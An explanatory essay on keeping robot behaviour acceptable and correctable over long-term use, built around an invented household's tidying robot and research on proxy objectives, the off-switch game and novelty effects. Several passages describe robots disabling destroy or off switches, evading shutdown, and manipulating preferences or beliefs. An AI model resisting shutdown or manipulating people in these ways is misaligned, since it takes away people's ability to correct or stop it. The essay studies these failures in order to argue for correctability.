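# Sustainable and revisable robot behaviour in long-term human-robot interaction

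## What sustainable and revisable behaviour means

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots deal with one another. Most of its experiments put a person and a robot together briefly, for one defined task. Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024) write in their textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* that designing robots for varied users over long periods proved more difficult than first thought. A robot that stays with the same people raises two questions that a brief meeting hardly touches: whether people will keep accepting what it does, and whether they can change its behaviour when they no longer accept it.

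### A tidying robot over twelve weeks

An invented household illustrates both questions. Joan, who is 74 and has poor sight, lives with her daughter Petra and Petra's six-year-old son, Sam. A carer, Wim, comes three mornings a week to help Joan wash and walk. At the start of January, Petra brings home a one-armed wheeled robot that picks things up and puts them away. The manufacturer trained it only to minimise the number of objects out of place at six in the evening.

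In week 1 Sam follows the robot from room to room. In week 3 it sweeps his half-built wooden railway into the toy box, and Petra tells it to leave the living-room rug alone. In week 5 Wim finds track where he walks Joan up and down, and tells the robot to clear everything. After that it clears the rug on some days and not on others. Joan keeps finding her reading glasses in a drawer. She tells the robot to leave them, it apologises, and the next day they are in the drawer again. By week 8 she has stopped mentioning it. In week 12 the robot records its best evening so far, putting away 58 of 60 stray objects.

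This is *long-term interaction*, in which the same people meet the same robot often enough for novelty to wear off and expectations to form. Researchers define it slightly differently. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) defines it by repeated encounters over extended periods, which let a robot gather data about a person and refine its model of them. *Using Narrative to Enable Longitudinal Human-Robot Interactions* (Goodrich, Crandall and colleagues) reserves the term for interactions that span months or years, so twelve weeks barely qualifies.

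The robot's *policy* is the function by which it chooses its action in each situation, such as picking up a carriage that is on the rug at ten to six. A *fixed objective* is a measure of success that someone sets before deployment and that stays the same whatever people later say or do. In this house it is the six o'clock count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement as existing practice in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want. Developers represent human preferences with one unchanging reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and train the system to maximise it. The policy can then change in ways the objective penalises. Petra's instruction changes what the robot does on the rug, but the count still penalises every carriage it leaves there.

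A *norm* is a group's shared expectation about what one should or may do in a given context. In this house, the expectation that nobody moves Joan's walking stick is a norm. Sam's wish to keep his railway up overnight is only a preference until the others accept it. A *correction* is anything a person does to change how the robot behaves, such as pushing its arm, taking over the controls, giving a spoken instruction or adding a new rule. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026), a proposal for animal-like companion robots, lists correction as one form of feedback alongside praise, demonstration and verbal instruction.

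### The two criteria

Robot behaviour is *sustainable* if the people it affects still accept it after repeated interaction and still have good reason to. It is *revisable* if they can change it without undue burden, and if the change lasts, goes no further than they intended and can be undone.

"The people affected" includes more than the owner. Wim did not buy the robot and Sam cannot read its menus, but its behaviour affects them both. The same problem arises in research on technology in public places. *How Problematic are Suspenseful Interactions?* (2025) draws on a definition that separates what is acceptable to the user from what is acceptable to people who happen to witness the use.

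A robot can fail any one condition of revisability while meeting the others. Take Petra's instruction about the rug. If giving it takes her forty minutes in an app, she will not bother with the next one. If the robot has stopped following it by Thursday, the change did not last. If the robot now ignores the whole living room, including the mug beside Joan's feet, the change is broader than Petra intended. And if Sam loses interest in railways in the spring and nobody can get the robot to clear the rug again, the household cannot undo its own correction. The effort also has to be manageable for each of them. Andriella and colleagues note that leaving configuration to users takes effort and disadvantages those who, like Joan, lack technical skill, time or confidence.

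The pairing of "sustainable" and "revisable" is a synthesis of ideas from separate literatures, not an established standard in robotics. On sustainability, Goodrich and colleagues call for a move from measures of single episodes to longer-term ones, and Menik and Jayalath want evaluation to check whether behaviour stays coherent across repeated interactions and changing social contexts. On revisability, Andriella and colleagues argue that being technically able to override a robot does not secure a person's autonomy, because the person also needs real opportunities to decide and act.

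### Acceptance and acceptability

The definition of sustainable behaviour requires both that people accept the behaviour and that they have good reason to, because either can be true without the other. Acceptance means that people in fact tolerate or welcome the behaviour. *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots* (2024) reports one definition of acceptance as the positive evaluation that motivates someone to use a technology and leads to its use. For social robots, it adds that people should not feel uncomfortable or out of place. Both are facts about users that researchers can collect.

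Acceptability is a judgement about reasons. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) used the example of nuclear waste repositories shared between countries to distinguish ethical acceptability from social acceptance. He argued that policy needs both, because studies of acceptance miss morally relevant features of such a project and ethical analysis usually leaves out the opinions of the people concerned. In *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*, van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues (2019) applied the distinction to smart electricity meters, quoting Taebi's description of an accepted technology as one "accepted or merely tolerated by a community". *How Problematic are Suspenseful Interactions?* instead treats "social acceptability" and "social acceptance" as names for one ill-defined concept, so the word in a paper's title doesn't reliably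 indicate which of the two its researchers measured.

Joan has merely tolerated what the robot does with her glasses. By week 8 she says nothing about them, and a survey would probably record no complaint. One explanation is that she bought a second pair and stopped caring. Another is that she still minds but has concluded that telling the robot is pointless. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe that state in people who want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it. They regard resignation as a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, add that institutions can lead people to accept data collection as inevitable. Their subject is personal data, so applying this work to a drawer full of glasses is an analogy, but the mechanism,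 in which people stop asking because asking changes nothing, carries over fairly well.

The remaining explanation is harder to detect. Joan may have decided that she never much liked reading in the afternoon. Elster (1983, online 2016), in *Sour grapes*, named this adaptive preference formation, after the fox who calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he expected to go without them, so Elster concludes that his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him, even though doing so leaves none of his wants unsatisfied. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, objects that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His objection holds for some of Joan's preferences too. For example, nobody has wronged her if the robot's gripper cannot fold towels in thirds and she comes to like them folded in half.

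One practical test is to give Joan a way to correct the robot that works and see whether she uses it. Her silence becomes informative once speaking up would change something. The test will detect resignation but may miss sour grapes, since a person who has talked herself out of wanting to read has nothing to correct. Her circumstances are better evidence in that case, because she used to read every afternoon and now she doesn't. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the general worry that deprived people adapt and then report more wellbeing than their situation warrants.

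Petra, by contrast, is enthusiastic. In January she liked a lived-in house. Suppose the robot also talks, and its makers tuned its remarks to make people interrupt it less often. Each evening it remarks on how calm the clear room looks. By late March Petra agrees, and the railway has begun to irritate her. Carroll and colleagues describe a close parallel. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves this more effectively than continuing to encourage her. It therefore soothes them, and Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

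If the later Petra's verdict is the one that matters, any persuasion that works counts as justified. Relying on the earlier Petra's verdict is also a problem, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that optimises for his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences an AI system should serve over time. Each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical, to the point of ruling out everything except doing nothing in many settings.

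Petra's preferences at any one moment don't settle the matter, so it makes more sense to look at how she formed them. Andriella and colleagues propose that a robot's influence can be ethical if it serves the user's own goals, if nobody hides it, and if the user knows enough to refuse it and is free to do so. The robot's remarks fail on transparency, since nobody told Petra what they were for. Van de Kaa and colleagues mention another approach, which treats acceptability as acceptance under ideal reasoning conditions. Under this test, it matters whether Petra would still like the bare room if she knew how she had come to like it, and perhaps she would. Neither test is foolproof, and the first leaves open whether Petra's "own goals" are the ones she had in January or in March. But both depend on how she was persuaded rather than how enthusiastic she is.

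### Why neither criterion implies the other

Both criteria are needed because a robot that people can correct may still not end up doing what they accept. In the household, the robot's behaviour can be both acceptable and correctable, only one of the two, or neither.

For example, behaviour is both sustainable and revisable if the robot leaves the railway alone until Sam's bedtime, everyone has good reason to be content with that, and someone can change the time with one sentence.

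Now suppose the factory has fixed the hour so that nobody can change it. The robot is as pleasant as before, and its behaviour causes no problems until Wim switches to evenings. A robot can also become uncorrectable through learning. Andriella and colleagues describe user models (a robot's stored picture of a person's preferences and habits) that are hard to correct because the learning process overweights behaviour that fits the picture and underweights behaviour that doesn't. The robot's own metrics don't reveal the problem, since its predictions look accurate and its confidence keeps rising.

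The reverse case is a robot that does whatever the last speaker told it. Each person can change its behaviour in seconds, it follows their instruction exactly, and they can undo the change with a word. But four people give it instructions, and Joan wants it to move slowly while Petra wants it to move fast. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses this kind of clash to illustrate competing preferences over a single robot. *COMMET* (2025), a system for home robots that run into conflicts with people mid-task, has a category for another person trying to command the robot while it is already executing something. After a month, nobody in the house can predict what the robot will do next, and they have good reason to stop tolerating it.

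Petra's rule about the rug did not last, so whether the behaviour was revisable depends on what it means for a correction to last. If a correction only has to hold until someone deliberately changes it again, the pliable robot passes and a robot that forgets overnight fails. If it also has to survive other people's corrections, revisability requires a way of settling disputes. The weaker requirement makes a better definition because it separates a fault in the robot's memory from a disagreement in the family.

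Joan's glasses are an example of the last combination. She has good reason to object to the drawer, and the only setting that would change it is in an app on Petra's phone, in type too small for Joan to read.

Sustainability and revisability are defined independently, but in practice a robot that nobody can correct will probably stop being sustainable after some years because families change.

### Corrigibility, self-adaptation and the environment

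AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible robot's behaviour may still not be revisable. The robot that apologises to Joan and then puts her glasses in the drawer does not resist her correction, but the correction has no effect. A robot's tidying can also be revisable even though the robot is not corrigible. It might follow every instruction about toys perfectly and still roll out of reach when someone goes for the off switch.

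*Self-adaptation* means that the robot changes without anyone asking it to. Andriella and colleagues sort changes in robot behaviour partly by who starts them. In customisation, the user specifies the change. In adaptation, the robot responds to its surroundings, for instance by turning to face whoever is speaking. In personalisation, it learns a lasting model of one person and acts on that. They place these on a continuum because real robots mix them. Self-adaptation may well help to keep behaviour sustainable. For example, if a robot notices Joan's afternoon habit and brings her the glasses, she doesn't have to correct it. But self-adaptation doesn't make behaviour more revisable unless she can also stop it, and it can make behaviour less revisable if next week's learning overwrites what she said this week.

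Sustainability in this sense is not directly about low environmental impact. In their list of values for smart meters, van de Kaa and colleagues define environmental sustainability as energy consumption that does not burden the environment. A robot could use little electricity and still become unbearable over time. Its power use might be one of someone's reasons for or against having it in the house, in which case it affects acceptability like any other reason.

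### One good encounter and the hundredth

If a robot does something objectionable in 2% of its encounters, a single trial will look fine 98% of the time. But if the failures are independent, the chance of a hundred encounters without a failure is about 13% (0.98^100). A household of four will reach a hundred encounters within weeks.

People change over repeated encounters, so the arithmetic overstates what a single trial can show by treating the hundredth encounter as a repeat of the first. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), a study of a robot in a public café, summarises earlier work in which engagement dipped or changed as novelty faded, and expectations about the robot's role shifted. Goodrich and colleagues describe a "trust trap" that can then settle in, a stable pattern in which people over-rely on the robot or abandon it, although other stable patterns would serve nearly everyone better.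 Andriella and colleagues add that the effects of short encounters are easier to reverse, while over long ones the risks of personalisation can accumulate and become entrenched. A one-hour study of Sam in week 1 would have correctly found a delighted child, but that finding would have applied only to week 1.

There is little evidence about the later weeks of interaction. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) warns that short trials may misrepresent long-term adoption, since early behaviour often differs considerably from settled use, and notes that most evaluations of navigation aids still last only a few hours. Its own study of blind people using a guiding robot had three sessions over three weeks. Longer deployments exist, but *RoboCafé in the Open* finds that most field studies either look at isolated encounters or pool them across different users, and few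 follow the same individuals across encounters. Pooled figures could stay flat for twelve weeks even if one user gave up on the robot and another was won over.

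## Why a fixed objective can fail over time, and when it does not

By week 12, the tidying robot had its best score yet, but the household had accumulated reasons to object. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model in which this happens without any malfunction, and worked out the conditions under which it must happen.

### A robot that pursues part of what people want

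The model has one person and one robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, each represented by a number. A utility function combines the attributes into a single measure of how well off she is, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

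The person can only change the world through the robot, and she cannot tell it about all L attributes, because some are hard to measure and others never occurred to her. So she gives it a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in that covers only J of them, where J < L. The robot changes the world to raise the proxy score until it reaches the maximum or, if there is no maximum, keeps raising it without limit. This is the model's only assumption about how the robot behaves. The proxy is correct about the attributes it covers, since the person does want more of each.

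By Theorem 1, if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its floor. Suppose that the proxy omits privacy and that privacy is still above its floor. The robot could then lower privacy slightly and spend the freed resources on tidiness. This would raise its score, so it was not yet in its final state. The argument holds even if the robot gives up a lot of privacy for a tiny gain in tidiness.

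An attribute at its floor may be no great loss, so Theorem 2 concerns how far the person's utility can fall. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually take the person to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

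Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler conditions that guarantee compactness. As an attribute increases, the extra utility it brings for the resources it uses must shrink toward zero. Each attribute must contribute to utility and to resource use independently of the others, and raising any attribute must always use at least some minimum amount of resources. Diminishing returns are plausible in a house, where putting away the fifty-eighth toy matters less than putting away the first.

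### The household in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The same arithmetic applies to a household that cares about speed, tidiness, quiet and privacy. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, none of which can go below zero. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so each extra point of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last.

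In January the house is quiet and private but tidying is slow and patchy, at 2 for speed, 2 for tidiness, and 6.78 each for quiet and privacy. The manufacturer scores only speed and tidiness. To raise them the robot drives faster, which is noisier, and films more rooms and opens more drawers, which costs privacy. If it raises speed and tidiness together and wastes nothing, it passes through these states:

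| Stage | Speed and tidiness (each) | Quiet and privacy (each) | Robot's score | Household's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| Best for the household | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Until all four attributes reach 5, the household's utility rises with the robot's score, and anyone who evaluated the robot during that stretch would have approved of the objective. After that, utility falls while the score keeps rising. By the third row, the score is at 96% of its maximum and the household is no better off than in January. Gaining the last 4% lowers utility by another 3.42 points. Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't help, because utility ends at 14.14 for any pair. Even with three of the four attributes scored, it ends at 17.32, slightly below the start.

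The loss has a limit here because the floor is zero. For the loss to be unlimited, as in Theorem 2, the floors must be low enough and lowering an attribute must always free resources. Under the sum-of-squares constraint, lowering an attribute frees resources only while its value stays at or above zero. Suppose instead that the exponentials of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The balanced state then has a utility of about 12.9. With floors at -10, the robot ends at a utility of about -12, and with floors at -100, it ends at about -192. Lowering the floors from -10 to -100 therefore reduces the household's utility by about 180 points, while raising the robot's score by about two millionths of a point.

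Real floors probably differ between attributes. Noise has something like a floor, because people can leave the room. Privacy has a much lower floor in a house where a carer washes Joan and the robot has a camera.

A robot with an incomplete objective can still be better than no robot. If the house had started at 2 on all four attributes, the same robot would have raised its utility from 8 to 14.14, though this is well short of the possible 20.

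Objectives can also fail because they reward the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its real goal but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. It shows that if the proxy gives even a twentieth of that reward for staying at an intermediate step, the policy with the best average score stays there. For example, a household robot that gets a little credit for having toys in its tray, ready to put away, might never empty the tray.

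All of these failures can happen without the robot deceiving anyone. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. Their developers want safe and comfortable driving, and might train the car to imitate human drivers as a proxy. The paper adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy. A software update that makes the tidying robot better at its job could therefore move it from the second row of the table to the fourth.

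### Changing the objective at intervals

The manufacturer's choice of attributes was sound in January. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start, speed and tidiness each have a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.07 each for quiet and privacy, so the robot was improving the attributes from which the household had most to gain. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1. Beyond that point, quiet and privacy have the higher sensitivities, so the proxy is out of date.

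One remedy is to let the person change the proxy. In the extended model, she checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because between two of them the robot could destroy a great deal of privacy for a tiny gain in tidiness. If she has to plan for that worst case, her best option is to switch the robot off immediately.

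Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. They also assume a smooth, concave utility function and a smooth, convex constraint, which rules out increasing returns. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, all strictly higher than the rest, then any increase in the proxy score near the current state also increases utility. By repeatedly updating the proxy this way, the person can get steady improvement until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough relative to how often she checks. A slow robot that she checks every week could be as safe as a fast one that she checks every hour.

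Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the score is then a gain in utility, but there may be no gains left to make. In the January house, quiet and privacy already use 92 of the 100 units, and the best split of the remaining 8 gives speed and tidiness 2 each. Combining the two remedies works better. At each check, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades between them and leaves the others unchanged. Trading quiet for speed brings both to 5. Trading privacy for tidiness brings those to 5 as well, so the household reaches its optimum of 20 after two instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to an optimum under their assumptions, though they acknowledge that restricting a robot's impact and making it efficient are both hard in practice.

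The proof does not fully cover the household, though, because it assumes one person who always knows how much each attribute matters to her and whose preferences never change. If Sam outgrows his railway, or the robot itself changes Petra's tastes, even an objective that was complete in January goes out of date. Updating then matters more, but steady improvement is no longer guaranteed because there is no longer one fixed utility to improve.

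### Why an uncertain robot accepts a veto

Updating also requires the robot to allow it. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent updates, since it usually scores nothing while it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would remove that incentive.

In the off-switch game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

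Suppose the robot is about to clear the rug, but Sam may still be building. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to clearing the rug being worth +10 to Petra and 0.4 to its being worth -10. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game with similarly simple probabilities.) Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and Petra decides correctly, the rug gets cleared only when that is worth +10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because Petra can use information the robot lacks to veto a bad action.

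If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Petra is cooking, though, and sometimes waves the robot on without looking. If she is wrong with probability e, whether or not the rug should be cleared, the expected value of waiting is 6 - 10e. This is more than the 2 expected from clearing the rug right away only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that clearing the rug is a mistake. In general, when the gain and the loss are the same size, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be by following its own best guess.

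Over months this could work against the household. As the robot collects evidence about Petra, its confidence might rise from 0.6 to 0.95, and it would then wait only if she erred less than one time in twenty. If it became certain, it would wait only if she never erred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

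A robot's confidence in its objective is sometimes justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. The problem is unjustified confidence, and the self-confirming user models that Andriella and colleagues describe would produce a lot of it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but more uncertainty than the evidence justified made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

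The game also leaves out the burden of interrupting Petra with questions. If she errs one time in ten, waiting yields 5, which is 3 more than acting, so a question isn't worth asking if the interruption reduces the payoff by more than 3. A robot that puts away sixty objects an evening could ask a lot of questions.

The off-switch game also has only one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other ways to learn what the person wants, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves the repeated version for later work. Even if that version gave a good result, a veto stops only one action, and nothing in the game makes the robot remember on Thursday what Petra vetoed on Wednesday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that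 people can turn an agent off safely, that the agent neither blocks nor forces the use of the switch, and that it otherwise does its job well, but none of these requirements makes a correction last.

### Are the two criteria just a better objective?

Someone who favours optimisation can accept all of this and conclude that designers need to specify objectives more carefully. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot failed because its objective left something out, and they agree that better optimisation helps if the objective is complete. On this view, if people care about being able to correct a robot (revisability) and about still having good reason to live with it next year (sustainability), designers should include both in the objective. The off-switch game suggests that designers need not specify all of this explicitly, because a robot that maximises a person's utility under uncertainty will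 defer to her without a separate rule.

Much of this is correct. Any consistent ranking of a finite set of behaviours can be written as a score to maximise, so optimisation doesn't rule out behaviour that meets both criteria. The difficulty is writing the right score, and a recent proposal gives an idea of how far a careful attempt can get.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed an objective meant to keep people able to reach many different goals, without the robot needing to know which ones they want. For each person and each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that the person will reach it, with a discount for delay. It applies an exponent to each estimate (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), then adds up the results for each person. The base-2 logarithm of that sum is the person's power in bits, so someone who can reliably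 choose between eight outcomes has 3 bits. The robot then combines everyone's figures, giving most weight to the people with the least power, which in this household probably means Joan.

This objective leads the robot to ask for confirmation. Suppose Petra makes a mistake in one choice out of ten and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. If the robot obeys her first order, her discounted chance of getting what she meant is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, that rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because it adds delay and another chance of a mistake, so the robot asks only once.

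The robot also makes binding commitments when it can, because people plan better if they know what it will do. If it promises to leave the rug alone until half past seven, more of Sam's railways become possible. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person. Sam is six and not perfectly rational, but the reasoning still seems sound.

These results support the argument for a better objective. Asking first helps people correct the robot, and making commitments helps them live with it. In this model, both behaviours come from optimising a measure that the designers chose in advance.

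The same objective also has worse consequences. Heitzig and Potham model a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button because losing its help for good would permanently reduce the person's power. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press either button too often or its help makes too much difference to them. The robot therefore has less reason to let Joan pause it as it becomes more useful to her. A family that wants to get rid of the robot in month ten may find that it has made this impossible in order to preserve their power.

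Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. They are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's combined power. Disabling the button is clearly a failure by the standard of revisability, regardless of its effect on combined power, but that judgment requires a standard separate from the robot's score.

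They do not fully trust the score either. Their robot maximises it only softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always the best one. They do this because the measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power, which full maximisation might push to bad values. This is the problem of the omitted attribute again, in an objective designed to avoid disempowering people. So far they have informal predictions and proofs in small models, and they leave tests with real people to later work.

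*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead uses several objectives in strict order of priority. Nayebi starts from five requirements for a corrigible agent: it should shut down when asked, not prevent shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, build only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise do its job. He proves that no single reward signal can ensure all five across a class of environments where the agent can gain a large reward by tampering with its reward signal and earns positive reward in some states that people regard as catastrophic. His alternative puts deference to people first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. In a one-round off-switch game, this ordering ensures every requirement except the one about building other agents, which doesn't apply there.

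Someone still fixes that order in advance, so Nayebi's result supports a qualified version of the argument for a better objective. Designers can build correction into the objective if correction takes priority over the task and the robot can't trade it away for extra tidiness. But Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can be perfectly correctable and still leave people worse off. His guarantee of benefit requires a person who switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and Joan stopped being that vigilant around week 8.

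Joan's silence also shows why the criteria are still needed after someone has written them into an objective. Suppose the manufacturer measures sustainability by counting complaints per week and lowers the robot's score for each one. The robot could then improve its score by teaching her that complaining is useless. A better measure would not have that flaw, but it might have a different one. Someone must be able to notice the flaw and change the measure, which is part of revisability.

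### Settling for good enough

*Satisficing*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for behaviour that is good enough and then stopping. Laurel Riek applied it to social robots in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)*. Riek lists "sustainability", in the sense of long-term interaction, among six key challenges, and asks what happens when the novelty wears off and how a robot should adapt as people's preferences change. Since such problems may never have exact solutions, Riek suggests building robots that handle them well enough to operate among people. Riek leaves open how much a robot must be able to do and how much failure people will tolerate.

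Satisficing works well with the household's numbers. If the robot stops when speed and tidiness add up to 10, it stops at the household's optimum. Choosing exactly 10 would take luck, but on the path in the table, any target between 4 and 13.56 leaves the household better off than in January. The harm comes from the last few percent of the score, which a satisficing robot never tries to get. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation as a defence against badly specified objectives.

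The weakness of a target is that many different states can meet it. If speed and tidiness are at 5 each and quiet and privacy are at zero, the robot still scores 10, but the household's utility is only 10. A target therefore protects people only if the robot also avoids needlessly sacrificing things it doesn't score.

Constant optimisation can also interfere with the task. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot that keeps replacing its route with one that is less than 1% better and so delays setting off. Howard proposes switching routes only when the improvement exceeds a threshold and outweighs any loss from switching. His example uses a small simulated grid, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is in real robots. In a house, switching less often would also let Joan learn which way the robot goes.

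Satisficing helps less with revisability. Someone still sets the target in advance, and if Sam stops caring about railways, the robot will keep aiming for the old target. But satisficing does limit the damage a wrong objective can do, which gives people more time to notice the error and correct it.

### Where a fixed objective is enough

A fixed objective is adequate when the task is narrow, the measurement is complete and people's preferences are stable. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, a task is narrow when the robot can hardly affect the attributes that its objective omits. Measurement is complete when the objective includes everything people care about and weighs it as they would. If people's preferences are stable, a complete objective remains complete over time.

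Keeping the robot's battery above 20% comes close to being an objective that can safely stay fixed. It covers nearly everything people want from the battery, and their preferences about charge level are unlikely to change. Even so, the task has to stay narrow. If the quickest way to charge is to park beside Joan's bed with a fan running, pursuing the objective affects her sleep, which the objective doesn't measure.

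A fixed objective is also less likely to fail on a short job. A robot that the family hires for a weekend to pack boxes may never reach the point where a higher score no longer means a better house, and its objective has little time to go out of date. The same incomplete objective becomes risky when the robot stays for a year and keeps improving.

Some limits should stay fixed even when someone wants to change them. Sam may want the arm to move faster, but he should not be able to raise its maximum speed. A limit like that is easy to test before the robot arrives, and it doesn't depend on who gave the last instruction. It also doesn't determine what the robot should do within the limit, so the household can still change the tidying rules every week.

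A useful check for any other objective is to ask the people who live with the robot whether they can imagine it scoring well while they have good reason to object. They would need a while to think of such a case for the battery level, but Sam could immediately describe one for the six o'clock count.

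## What months of use do to people's acceptance

The procedures for updating an objective assumed that a person's preferences stay the same, but people's opinion of the robot itself usually changes within weeks. Their early interest in a new robot, called the *novelty effect*, fades with use. A few research groups have followed the same people for weeks or months to find out what happens after it fades.

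### How quickly interest fades

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a Japanese elementary school, where Takayuki Kanda's group put two identical humanoid robots in an open corridor near the first- and sixth-grade classrooms for two weeks. *Towards Long-Term Social Child-Robot Interaction*, by Coninx, Baxter and colleagues, reports that children who were free to choose spent less time with the robots as the trial went on. The decline was most noticeable in the second week.

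Children with a robot at home lose interest almost as fast. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) followed 321 children aged eight and nine who had a Cozmo, a small toy robot, for eight weeks. The researchers collected data six times, and acceptance fell most sharply after two to four weeks. Hardly any child rejected the robot at the outset. Most of those who lost interest played with it at first, then either stopped or used it on and off.

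Adults in another home study took about two months to get past the novelty of a Karotz, a stationary, rabbit-shaped device 30 centimetres tall. It read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and occasionally spoke unprompted. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, interviewed 21 people who lived with one between October 2012 and May 2013. The two-month figure is specific to this device. De Graaf and colleagues mention a smartphone study in which the novelty had ended and use had settled after four weeks, and they suggest that the timing depends on how often and how intensively people use the technology.

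### From exploring to routine

De Graaf and colleagues divide acceptance into six phases. People form expectations, encounter the robot, decide to adopt it, adapt it to their needs, integrate it into daily life and finally identify with it as a personal object. The phases can overlap or repeat, and people can drop out at any point. The researchers scheduled one round of interviews for the expected start of each phase and sorted what people described into types of experience. The table shows some of these types as percentages of everything people described in each round.

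| Time of interview | People interviewed | Exploring | Growing familiar | Routines | Attachment | Seeing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Day of arrival | 21 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 2 weeks after | 18 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 month | 17 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 months | 13 | 7 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 7 | 1 | 22 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

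Participants talked about exploring most after two weeks and had almost stopped by six months. They rarely mentioned routines until the second month, and most had still not settled into sustained use when the novelty wore off. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that losing novelty and forming habits are separate processes. They cite general research on habits, in which a new behaviour took an average of 66 days to become established, ranging from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing fifty push-ups after morning coffee.

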